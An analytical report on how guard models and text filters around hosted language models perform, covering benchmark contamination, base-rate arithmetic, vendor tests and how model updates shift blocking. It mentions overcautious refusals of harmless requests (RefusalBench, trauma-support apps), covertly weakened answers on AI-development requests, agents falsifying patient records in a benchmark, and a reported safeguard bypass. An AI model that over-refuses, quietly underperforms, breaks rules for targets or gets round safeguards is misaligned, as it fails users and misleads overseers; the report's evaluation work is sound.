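A guard model can do well on a public test because it has trained on similar examples. In GuardBench, the two models with the highest F1 on Toxic Chat (0.82 each) had trained on another part of that dataset. The best of the other models scored 0.68. One of the top two, Toxic Chat T5, scored only 0.58 on a large mix of English prompts.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public sets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that Granite Guardian might be a better choice for deployers who expect new kinds of attack.

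That advice is doubtful, because the two groups of prompts have different mixes. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, compared with 800 of the 1,300 public ones. Accuracy on the new prompts is therefore mostly a detection rate, while accuracy on the public prompts also gives credit for leaving harmless messages alone. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of the detection rates themselves:

- Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the new ones, so its drop is real.
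- Granite Guardian caught about half of each group, but it also flagged about a third of all harmless prompts. Its gap is small because it was already weak on familiar prompts.
- Llama Guard 3 (8B) lost 26 points of accuracy, yet it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either group. Nearly all of its apparent drop comes from the change in the mix.

The margin of error for the 145 new prompts is about 8 points either way, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result. But the new prompts came from the study, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that seemed likely to succeed. They were also subtler than the public ones. Qwen3Guard may have learned the public prompts during training, or it may be poor at subtle cases. In both cases, a deployer can't rely on the 91% and needs to test the filter on prompts its developers have never seen.

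Accuracy also falls against people who adapt to the filter.

### Other languages, long inputs, reasoning and tool calls

Bassani and Sanchez used a translation model to turn about 31,000 English prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. On the GuardBench leaderboard, MD-Judge has an F1 of 0.86 on the English prompts and 0.66 on the Italian. Poor translation is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because native speakers gave a sample of about 100 translated prompts in each language an average rating above 4 out of 5, and some other models' scores fell far less.

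Guard models don't always do worse in languages other than English, though. Most of those in TRACE scored higher on the Chinese prompts than on the English ones. Llama Guard 4 was an exception, scoring 0.69 in English and 0.57 in Chinese.

A filter can perform much worse on long prompts than on short ones. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) studied a filter that compares an open-weight model's internal states on a prompt with its internal states on 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples. On prompts of up to 256 tokens, the filter's AUROC averaged 0.74 across two models. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, it was 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

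The drop had two main causes. The stored examples were all short, and internal states change as a text gets longer. The filter also read only the state at the final token, where one harmful sentence in a long document may leave little trace. Ronchetti added a second set of longer examples and took readings throughout the text, which raised the AUROC to 0.83. A deployer who had tested the original filter only on short questions would have missed the problem.

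Reasoning traces, the text some models write before they answer, are harder to judge than prompts. In TRACE, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 0.86 on prompts and 0.60 on traces, and the best score on traces was 0.84. The guard models were also very bad at pointing to the passage that made a text unsafe, so a person who reviews a flagged trace may have to read all of it. These problems mainly affect deployers that run an open-weight model, since several builders of closed models do not return the full reasoning.

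Mozilla.ai tested two judge models, GLIDER and FlowJudge, on 13,054 examples of tool calls. Neither model was designed for this task, which was to decide whether a call used an available tool, suited the user's request and included enough information to run. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.50. FlowJudge did best when the prompt included worked examples, but it often gave a different verdict when rerun on the same data.

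General-purpose models can do better, at least on routine actions. *OSGuard* (2026) tests them as guards for agents that operate a computer. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, judged 79.9% of actions correctly, including all the standard ones. But no guard had an average F1 above 0.48 on actions from tasks with added risks.

Guard models may struggle with agents partly because the format is unfamiliar. Pham and colleagues presented each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's steps. They then used these to further train a small version of Qwen3Guard. Its F1 on three tests with unfamiliar formats or policies rose by 0.45 on average, while its scores on ordinary prompts and replies hardly changed. These are the developers' own results, but they suggest that anyone deploying an agent should look for a guard model trained on records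 of agents' steps.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its wrapper has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which would be better than most of the results above. Each day the wrapper

- catches 900 harmful requests,
- misses 100 harmful requests, and
- flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests.

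Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are correct. Checking every flag by hand, at one minute each, would take about 23 people working eight-hour days. If the pharmacy instead blocked flagged requests automatically, it would turn away about 11 harmless requests for every harmful one.

A better detection rate would barely change the share of flags that are correct. Even if the wrapper caught all 1,000 harmful requests, that share would be about 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%, because the wrapper would flag only 999 harmless requests.

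The same arithmetic affects F1. The pharmacy's wrapper would score 0.94 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but 0.15 on its real traffic, with the same detection and false-positive rates. Most public tests are closer to the even mix. Toxic Chat has the lowest share of harmful items in GuardBench, at 7%, which is still 70 times the share in the pharmacy's traffic. Before choosing a wrapper, a deployer therefore needs to know the detection and false-positive rates separately and estimate how much of its own traffic is harmful.

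How much a false flag matters depends on what happens next. A customer who gets a standard refusal to a question about ibuprofen may give up or ask somewhere less reliable. If the flag only sends the question to a slower, more accurate check, the customer may notice only a short delay.

### Who runs the tests?

Companies that sell guardrails also publish comparisons of them. Guardrails AI's *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* advertises a ranking of leading products, and Fiddler AI's *2025 benchmarks report* (2025) compares guardrails on speed, cost and accuracy. Both companies have a financial interest in the results, and they choose which rivals to include, which settings to use and what counts as an error. Guardrails AI has at least released its data and code, so others can repeat the test.

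Error rates can look low when developers test their own models. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which introduces a guard model, reports that the model wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless prompts (0.4%), while an untuned model flagged 85 (36%). The prompts came from the field the guard model was built for, and the sample is small. With one error in 238, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%, which on the pharmacy's traffic would mean about 23,000 wrongly flagged requests a day instead of about 4,200.

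Some vendors rely on outside tests. IBM Research reports in *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* that the company's Granite Guardian models hold six of the top ten places on the GuardBench leaderboard. The benchmark's creators, Bassani and Sanchez, work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and do not sell guard models. Their original paper came out before Granite Guardian, but the leaderboard confirms IBM's count. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B is first with an average F1 of 0.86, ahead of the best models from NVIDIA (0.82) and Meta (0.78).

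However, the leaderboard's average gives a lot of weight to multilingual performance. Five of its six scores come from the same collection of prompts in five languages, and the sixth is for replies in English. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B leads MD-Judge by 12 points on the full average but by only about 2 points on the two English scores. The larger gap should matter to a company with customers across Europe, but a pharmacy that serves only English speakers could reasonably ignore most of it. The leaderboard also lists only open models, so it doesn't compare Granite Guardian with hosted services from Microsoft or Amazon.

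Artificial Analysis is an outside tester, but it produced its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models were among those tested. It describes the analysis as independent and publishes the prompts it gave to each model. Its 7,232 test items came from three public sets, including Toxic Chat. It scored only prompts, so the results don't measure how well the models check replies.

Red Hat and Mozilla.ai have a smaller stake. They offer tools for running or comparing guardrails, so they benefit if readers decide they need such tools, but they gain little if a particular detector performs best. Many academic researchers, including Na and Pham, also have a stake because they test guard models they built themselves.

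### Why use an imperfect filter?

A filter that misses one harmful request in ten still stops the other nine. Many people who ask for something harmful are curious, angry or careless, and won't spend long trying to get around a refusal. The filter can also catch the underlying model's mistakes when the user has done nothing wrong. The model may itself refuse harmful requests that the filter misses, and a deployer can add a second filter.

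How much a second filter helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table shows the results of applying two filters, each with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, to the pharmacy's million requests.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught, of 1,000 | Harmless requests flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Two filters with unrelated mistakes; either can block | 990 | About 19,900 | 5% |
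| Two filters with unrelated mistakes; both must agree | 810 | About 100 | 89% |
| Two filters with identical mistakes | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

If either filter can block a request, the pharmacy misses only 10 harmful requests a day instead of 100, but it flags twice as many harmless ones. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for rare and very serious harms. Requiring both filters to agree nearly eliminates false flags but lets more harmful requests through, so it suits lesser harms such as rude language. If the filters make identical mistakes, the second one only adds cost and delay.

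Real pairs of filters usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Guard models often start from the same few general-purpose models and train on the same public data, so they are likely to share some blind spots even when they come from different companies. This fits Young's results, in which Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, the two most accurate models on the public prompts, both did far worse on the same 145 new ones.

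Filters that work in different ways should overlap less. Red Hat suggests using fast pattern rules for a few specific conditions and a slower classifier for everything else. The rules in its test were poor at recognising attacks in general, but a rule that looks for payment card numbers can work well.

A second check can also use information that the first one doesn't have. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes a workshop where 35 participants compared language-model judges with and without tools such as web search, using answers to questions from refugees and asylum seekers. The two kinds of judge agreed 90% of the time, but in one case the judge with tools found a factual error the other missed and lowered the answer's rating from a pass to borderline. For the pharmacy, a check that looks up each dose in the medicine's official leaflet would probably add more than a second guard model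 that reads only the chatbot's reply.

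## What has broken when hosted models changed?

A wrapper that passed its tests can still have problems when the model's builder changes the model. Since 2025, changes at Google and Anthropic have disabled an app for survivors of sexual violence, caused a filter to block more harmless coding requests, and changed how refusals are returned to a deployer's software. In most of these cases, users lost answers they should have received. The clearest case of weakened protection, an eating-disorder chatbot called Tessa, is older. The incidents rarely come with measurements, so they provide little evidence of how much a text filter's error rates change between model versions.

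### What a builder can change

A hosted model has several parts that its builder can change separately. The table shows how each kind of change could affect the pharmacy's chatbot.

| What changes | Example | How it could reach the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | The builder retrains the model | Replies have a new style, so the output filter's scores shift; the model may refuse fewer of the requests that the filter misses |
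| Serving software | The builder moves the model to different chips | A bug garbles replies or cuts them short, and the filter has never seen such text |
| The builder's own filters | The builder tightens its filter for questions about poisons | The builder blocks questions that the wrapper allowed; after a loosening, the wrapper has to catch more by itself |
| The meaning of a version name | A name with a March date starts to point to a model from May | The same effects as new weights, though the pharmacy's settings look unchanged |
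| Routing | An older model answers some of the questions | The filter checks replies from two models, and the pharmacy may have tested only one |
| Refusal or error format | A blocked request returns an empty reply instead of an apology | A rule that looks for the apology finds nothing, and the pharmacy's code treats the refusal as an answer |
| Retirement of a version | The builder shuts down the model | Requests fail, or the pharmacy has to retest everything by a deadline; if the model served as a judge, the check itself stops |

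Output checks are more exposed to these changes than input checks that don't use the underlying model. So is the pharmacy's own code, which has to recognise refusals, errors and model names. (The wrapper's supplier can make similar changes to its own service.)

### Tessa, 2022–2023

The chatbot Tessa relied on a script for safety, not on a filter around a language model. A team that the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped lead built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the version the team tested could only choose from prewritten replies, because the researchers thought AI was not ready to be used with patients who have eating disorders. The company Cass ran the chatbot for NEDA at no charge.

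In 2022 Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could write new replies. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. After a few more questions, Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

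NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Both statements could be true, since a contract can allow upgrades without requiring the supplier to announce each one.

They also disagreed about whether NEDA had any warning. Rauws said NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature earlier in 2023, while Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. Even if Rauws is right, a complaint about one answer doesn't prove that NEDA knew where the answer came from.

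In this case, the upgrade weakened protection because it let text reach users without passing through the script, which had worked like an extremely strict output filter. A separate check run by the charity might have caught the diet advice, but only if its rules covered statements that, as Maxwell pointed out, sound harmless to most people.

### Gemini, May 2025

In the spring of 2025, developers could request a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro under a name ending in its date, 03-25. On May 6, Google released a newer preview, 05-06, with new model weights. Developers then discovered that requests for the March version were getting answers from the May version.

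One developer posted evidence of this in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The developer had requested 03-25, but the "modelVersion" field in the response read 05-06. Before finding this, the developer had spent hours searching for a mistake in the code. The developer noted that a wrong model name normally produces an error.

The redirect applied to the Gemini API but not to Vertex AI, Google's platform for cloud customers. Developers in the same thread established this by running both versions on Vertex with a fixed random seed and the temperature, which controls how much a model varies its word choices, set to zero. The two versions' text, token probabilities and token counts were completely different. Two companies that requested the same version on the same day could therefore get different models, depending on which Google service they used.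 Another developer in the thread reported that internal evaluations were now "consistently failing in lots of cases".

The most serious complaint came from Jack Darcy, a developer in Brisbane whose app helped survivors of sexual violence turn their accounts into structured reports for legal use. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reports that, according to Darcy, therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used his apps. After the update, some users got stuck partway through telling their stories. Darcy said that InnerPiece, another developer's app for people with PTSD or a history of abuse, had become unusable too.

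The forum post *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* describes an app for trauma survivors with its own safety filter, which users could turn off. It says that when they did, the app still responded with compassion and clarity under the earlier model, but the 05-06 model refused or produced empty boilerplate even with every filter disabled. The app's own filter had not broken, but an outside filter can only hold back replies, so it could not make the new model write the ones it refused to give.

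Techzine concluded that the update had apparently made Google's safety settings unusable. But the settings may have worked exactly as before while the updated model refused more often. Google's settings don't affect the model's trained refusals, and the developers described replies such as "I can't help with that", which sound more like refusals by the model than blocks by a filter. Google confirmed that it knew of Darcy's report but did not explain the cause.

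It is also uncertain whether the redirect caused this failure. The developers blamed 05-06 in their post but didn't say which name the app requested, and another developer made the connection to the redirect. Either way, blocking increased, and nothing in the reports suggests that the new version let more harmful text through.

Another person replied to the post that, as far as they knew, 05-06 was an experimental model for feedback and testing, not for production. That is a reasonable criticism of building a service for vulnerable people on a preview. But in a later, more permissive definition, quoted in the forum thread *Vertex AI generative models return 404 NOT_FOUND*, Google allows developers to use previews in production and promises at least two weeks' notice before deprecating one, which is a short time to retest a wrapper.

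Google took eight days to reply formally to the complaints about the redirect. It thanked developers for their feedback on dated versions and promised to consider it, but made no specific commitment.

Google handled the next change somewhat better. It emailed developers that it would discontinue 05-06 on June 19, 2025, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*. But the old name kept working, and when a paying customer later complained of worse answers, a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* confirmed that it now led to the general gemini-2.5-pro model. A deployer expecting an error from the discontinued name would instead have received answers from a model it might never have tested.

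Developers still have trouble finding out in advance whether requests to a retired model will fail or go to a newer version. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, one developer asks which will happen with that preview, after finding no retirement date for it in Google's list of models.

### Serving faults and unexplained changes

Replies can also get worse when the model's weights and name stay the same. In September 2025, Anthropic published a post-mortem on three infrastructure bugs that had intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses since August. The company blamed the bugs alone, said it had fixed them, and denied that it ever reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

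Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. According to snowan's summary in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, each needs its own optimisations, but Anthropic aims for equivalent results on all of them. The first of three bugs appeared on August 5 and affected context-window routing (a context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside developers saw the case as an example of how hard it is to run one service on three hardware platforms.

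Version pinning offers little protection against this kind of fault, because the version doesn't change. The reported problem was the quality of replies, so the case is not evidence that protection weakened or blocking increased. A similar bug could still affect a wrapper. If a fault dropped a few words from the pharmacy's replies, "do not give to children under six" might become "give to children under six", and a filter that looks for abusive language would not catch the error.

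In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed another set of complaints, after users had reported for about a month that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes affecting Claude Code (its programming tool), its Agent SDK and its Cowork product, and found that the API was unaffected. A deployer could have noticed the decline in a chatbot built on the Agent SDK, but not in one that called the same model through the API. As in 2025, answer quality declined, with no reported change in blocking.

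Other complaints remain unconfirmed. In March 2026, users of Google AI Studio, a web workspace for trying out Gemini, complained that a stricter filter was erasing entire answers instead of stopping them partway. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, they were still waiting for an explanation about two weeks later. One user suspected a programming mistake rather than a decision to tighten the rules. The users collected examples of false positives but did not measure how often these occurred before and after the suspected change. In *Gemini API Instability During New Model Releases*, another developer complained that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a supposedly stable version, became unstable when new models were released.

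### Claude Fable 5's switch to another model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that check each request. If they detect one related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor), they stop Fable 5 from answering. The older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had deliberately made them cautious enough to catch some harmless requests.

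Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically and show the user a notice and a label naming the model that answered. On the API, switching is off until the developer sets it up, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Without that setup, the developer gets a refusal instead.

Anthropic discloses the switch to developers. Its *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response includes the name of the model that wrote the answer, and that a separate marker shows where one model took over from the other. The pharmacy's server would receive this information, but customers would see it only if the pharmacy chose to show it.

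A deployer who moves to Fable 5 from a model without such classifiers will see more blocking and a different refusal format. A refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success. If it comes before the model has written anything, the content is empty. The "stop_reason" field contains "refusal", and another field usually gives the category. Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates will never detect these refusals. An output filter that receives the empty text may well score it as harmless, and the pharmacy's customer would see a blank reply.

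Outside developers have had to add support for this in their software. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, reports the final refusal as "content_filter", according to its documentation, so code that checks Inspect's output only for "refusal" would miss it.

If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed reply and the developer has turned on switching, another model continues from the unfinished text. The pharmacy's filter would then check one reply written by two models. Only the requested model's name appears at the start of the stream, so the pharmacy's software has to look later in the stream for the second model's name.

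After a switch, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model for about an hour. These replies have no takeover marker, although they still name the model that answered. Opus could therefore answer a harmless question about opening hours because of something the customer asked ten minutes earlier.

The pharmacy might set off these classifiers more often than most businesses, because Anthropic's help page lists toxicology and drug design among the subjects that can trigger a switch. The checks also cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a leaflet about overdoses might set off a classifier even if the customer's question did not.

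Using one of these models as a judge could be harder still, because the prompt has to contain the suspicious message being judged. The classifiers can also refuse a prompt that tells the model to write out its reasoning, for instance in a "reasoning" field next to the verdict, and many judge prompts include a similar instruction. Anthropic still permits requests for a short explanation, so asking for that instead may be enough to avoid this second kind of refusal.

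At first, Anthropic did not tell users when it weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building systems to train them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An outside wrapper could not have detected the change, since a deliberately weakened answer looks like any other.

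In the system card that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic defended the safeguard by saying that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and that the safeguard avoided helping those most willing to break those terms. After researchers objected, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety, the company apologised and made the restriction visible. Willison welcomed this but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

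### New filters under the same model name

A builder can also change its filters without changing the model's name, as happened with Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. A deployer without another model ready would have been offline for nearly three weeks.

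Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic announced the change, but a deployer that kept requesting "claude-fable-5" got the new classifier anyway.

On August 6 Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. For a time, customers of different clouds could get different blocking from the same model. Anthropic also changed its recommended substitute for biology and chemistry questions from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Developers who let Anthropic choose the substitute get such changes automatically, while those who name their own can keep a model they have tested, as long as Anthropic permits it.

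Other Claude models now use the same approach. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes automatic switching for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which is again off by default on the API. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also have classifiers that can block requests.

### Why builders make these changes

Some updates fix safety faults. The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same and considered the risk minor, but it still trained the new classifier. Attackers could have continued to use the bypass if customers had been able to keep the old classifier.

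Older models may also have weaker protections. Anthropic notes, for instance, that Opus 4.6 has no classifier that blocks cybersecurity requests. But an older model is usually less capable of causing serious harm, so it may need less protection. Anthropic sets its safeguards according to each model's abilities.

Old versions also take up computing capacity. In 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. According to a reply in the thread *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, this helped maintain capacity for existing and new applications. Developers doubted that the suggested replacements were as good, and one complained that they cost more.

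A model's retirement can also force deployers to switch before they have a stable replacement. Google had planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on June 17, 2026. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a developer with a live service pointed out that the newer models were still previews. Google later moved the date to October 16, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*, so anyone who had hurried to meet the first deadline had done so unnecessarily.

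A redirect does at least keep an app running when a shutdown would break it. Some developers also liked the new Gemini preview, and one called its output "nothing short of stunning" (*What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?*, 2025). An automatic upgrade is probably better than an outage for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but an error may be safer for a pharmacy that has tuned its filter to one version, because the staff will notice it at once.

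None of these reasons requires a builder to keep quiet about an ordinary update, but giving notice is harder in an emergency. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks, Anthropic plans to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Deployers would then have no time to test their wrappers against the countermeasures before the change reached their users.

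## Do text filters still work on a new model version?

A filter that checks only the customer's message gives it the same score whichever model is used, but a filter that checks the reply scores text that changes with the model. No published study seems to have tested the same filter before and after a model update. There is separate evidence on how models' safety changes between versions and on how one filter performs on text from different models.

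Input filters also depend partly on the model. A filter that reads the whole conversation also reads the model's earlier replies, and in an agent, the model chooses which documents to fetch, which affects what the filter reads.

### How much harm gets through?

The number of harmful answers that get past an output filter is

harmful answers delivered = *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

where *N* is the number of harmful requests that reach the model, *a* is the share of them that the model answers harmfully, and *d* is the filter's detection rate on those answers. An input filter lowers *N*. A new model version can change both *a* and *d*.

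Suppose 10,000 harmful requests reach the pharmacy's model (these numbers are invented). The old version answers 2% of them, and the filter catches 90% of those answers. The new version answers 6%, and the filter catches only 70% of its answers.

| Situation | Harmful answers written | Blocked | Delivered to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model and old detection rate | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Only the model's answers change | 600 | 540 | 60 |
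| Only the detection rate changes | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Both change | 600 | 420 | 180 |

Either change alone triples the harm, and the two together multiply it by nine. The pharmacy's records might make the filter look more useful than before, because it now blocks 420 answers instead of 180. Someone would have to read the replies that the filter passed to find the 180 harmful ones.

A safer model can make up for a weaker filter. If the new version answered only 0.5% of the requests, it would write 50 harmful answers, and a filter that caught 70% would let through 15. But a safer model could also lower the filter's detection rate. If the builder's training mostly removes blatant harmful answers, the rest will be subtler and harder to catch.

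### How much does a model's safety change between versions?

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 prompts to four commercial models and later to their successors. Professional testers had written the prompts to elicit help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and the other half paired an equivalent request with an image. Annotators rated the harm in each reply without knowing which model had written it, producing 82,256 ratings. The table gives the attack success rates for each pair of models.

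| Old and new model | All prompts | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

Overall, the newer GPT and Claude models were less safe than the older ones, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models were safer. For a chatbot that accepts only text, though, GPT-5 was slightly safer than GPT-4o, and the newer Qwen model was slightly less safe than the older one. Claude's overall rate doubled but remained the lowest. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often than the older ones.

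The smaller changes in the table are uncertain. Seventeen people rated the first round and twelve the second, so a difference of a few points may partly come from the raters. For the first round, the paper's text also gives much lower figures than its table, with GPT-4o at 4% to 7% and Claude below 3%. If the lower figures are correct, the rises for GPT and Claude would be larger, and Qwen's overall improvement would almost disappear.

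Safety can also get worse in one generation and recover in the next. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models with an automated search for prompts that draw out harmful answers, run three times per model with different random seeds. The search's success rate was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. The rate was higher in every Gemma 3 run than in any run of Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs are too few to show a statistically significant difference, and Mitra doesn't claim one.

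Mitra also sent each model a standard set of 400 harmful prompts, without the search. The rates of harmful answers were much lower (5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%), but Gemma 3 was again the worst. Suppose a filter caught 90% of the harmful answers from every generation. For every 10,000 requests like these, it would let through 52 harmful answers from Gemma 2, 113 from Gemma 3 and 46 from Gemma 4.

Results for agents are mixed too. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with performance targets that they could reach more easily by breaking rules, for instance by falsifying patient records. It compared current models with their predecessors in nine product families. The rate of deliberate violations rose in four and fell in five.

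Some recent coding agents are clearly harder to compromise than earlier versions. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 on 719 matched combinations of a task and the software that runs the agent. In 227 of them, testers saw Opus 4.6 compromised at least once in four runs and Opus 4.8 never. The reverse happened in seven. Qwen3.8-27B improved on Qwen3.5-27B by a similarly wide margin.

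A new version can also refuse more without becoming safer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design, in which matched questions differed mainly in how dangerous the target protein was. It scored each model with Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, counting a refusal as a flag. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier Opus versions and was no better at recognising the dangerous requests, so its extra refusals were of harmless ones. An output filter can't help with this, as the developers of the trauma app found with Gemini.

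### Are model families more stable than this suggests?

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models on four public test sets, with more than 7 million replies. They concluded that models' tendencies to refuse and to give harmful answers are fairly stable within a family. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, the Llama models they compared, from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, gave harmful answers to at most about 0.1% of toxic prompts. They suggest that one version is a reasonable guide to others in the same family, provided the builder's training goals don't change.

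In the audit, stability is relative to the differences between model families, which are large. On OR-Bench, a set of borderline and harmful prompts, models gave harmful answers to between zero and 30% of the harmful prompts. The small Qwen models look stable by comparison, at 4.30%, 0.33% and 0.16% over three generations. For the pharmacy, however, that would be a 27-fold drop in the number of harmful answers its filter had to catch. The same change in reverse would give the filter 27 times as many to catch.

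Refusals of harmless prompts also varied between model versions. On ToxiGen, the refusal rate rose from 6.6% with Llama 2 to 17.1% with Llama 3, then fell to 8.6% with Llama 3.1. Comparing only Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 would miss most of this change.

Differences in the prompts probably explain another part of the disagreement. Ford and colleagues used prompts written to defeat safety training, and Mitra's search adapted to each model. The audit used fixed public sets of prompts, and many models gave almost no harmful answers to them. Such a test can't show much improvement, and it may miss a weakness that only a more determined user would find.

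Researchers also count different things. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful requests and gave harmful answers to 2.7%. About half of its replies were neither explicit refusals nor harmful answers. When the same model ran inside a drug-research agent, refusals fell to 8.7% and harmful answers to 1.3%. Counting only refusals would have made the agent look much less safe. An earlier version of Mitra's paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, which made the Gemma models look two to three times as vulnerable.

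Finally, whether a reply is labeled harmful often depends on the judge. The audit used two language models to label replies, and their labels matched closely for refusals but not for harm. Llama 3.1's rate of harmful answers on ToxiGen was 0.11% by one judge's labels and 1.12% by the other's. A tenfold difference between judges could easily hide a real difference between model versions or create a false one.

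A model family can therefore stay generally cautious, like Llama, or more permissive, like Qwen, while its rate of harmful answers changes severalfold between versions. A deployer that relies on an output filter needs to know that rate for the exact version it uses.

### Does the filter still catch the same share?

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would send the same requests to an old and a new version of a model, have people label both sets of answers, and run all the answers through the same filter at the same threshold. They could do this at any time with open-weight models, but with a hosted model they would have to collect the old version's answers before the builder retired that version.

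Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) came closest to answering this in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine guard models on answers that ten language models gave to jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.60 on answers from Llama 2 and 0.91 on answers from Starling. But most of the ten models were unrelated, and two versions of one model would probably differ less.

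F1 also depends on how many of the answers are harmful, which probably explains some of the spread. Eight of the nine guard models scored lowest on Llama 2, which refuses often and so would have given few harmful answers. The first Llama Guard scored only 0.44 there, although Meta trained it on answers from Llama models. If unfamiliar writing were the main problem, it should have scored relatively well on Llama 2.

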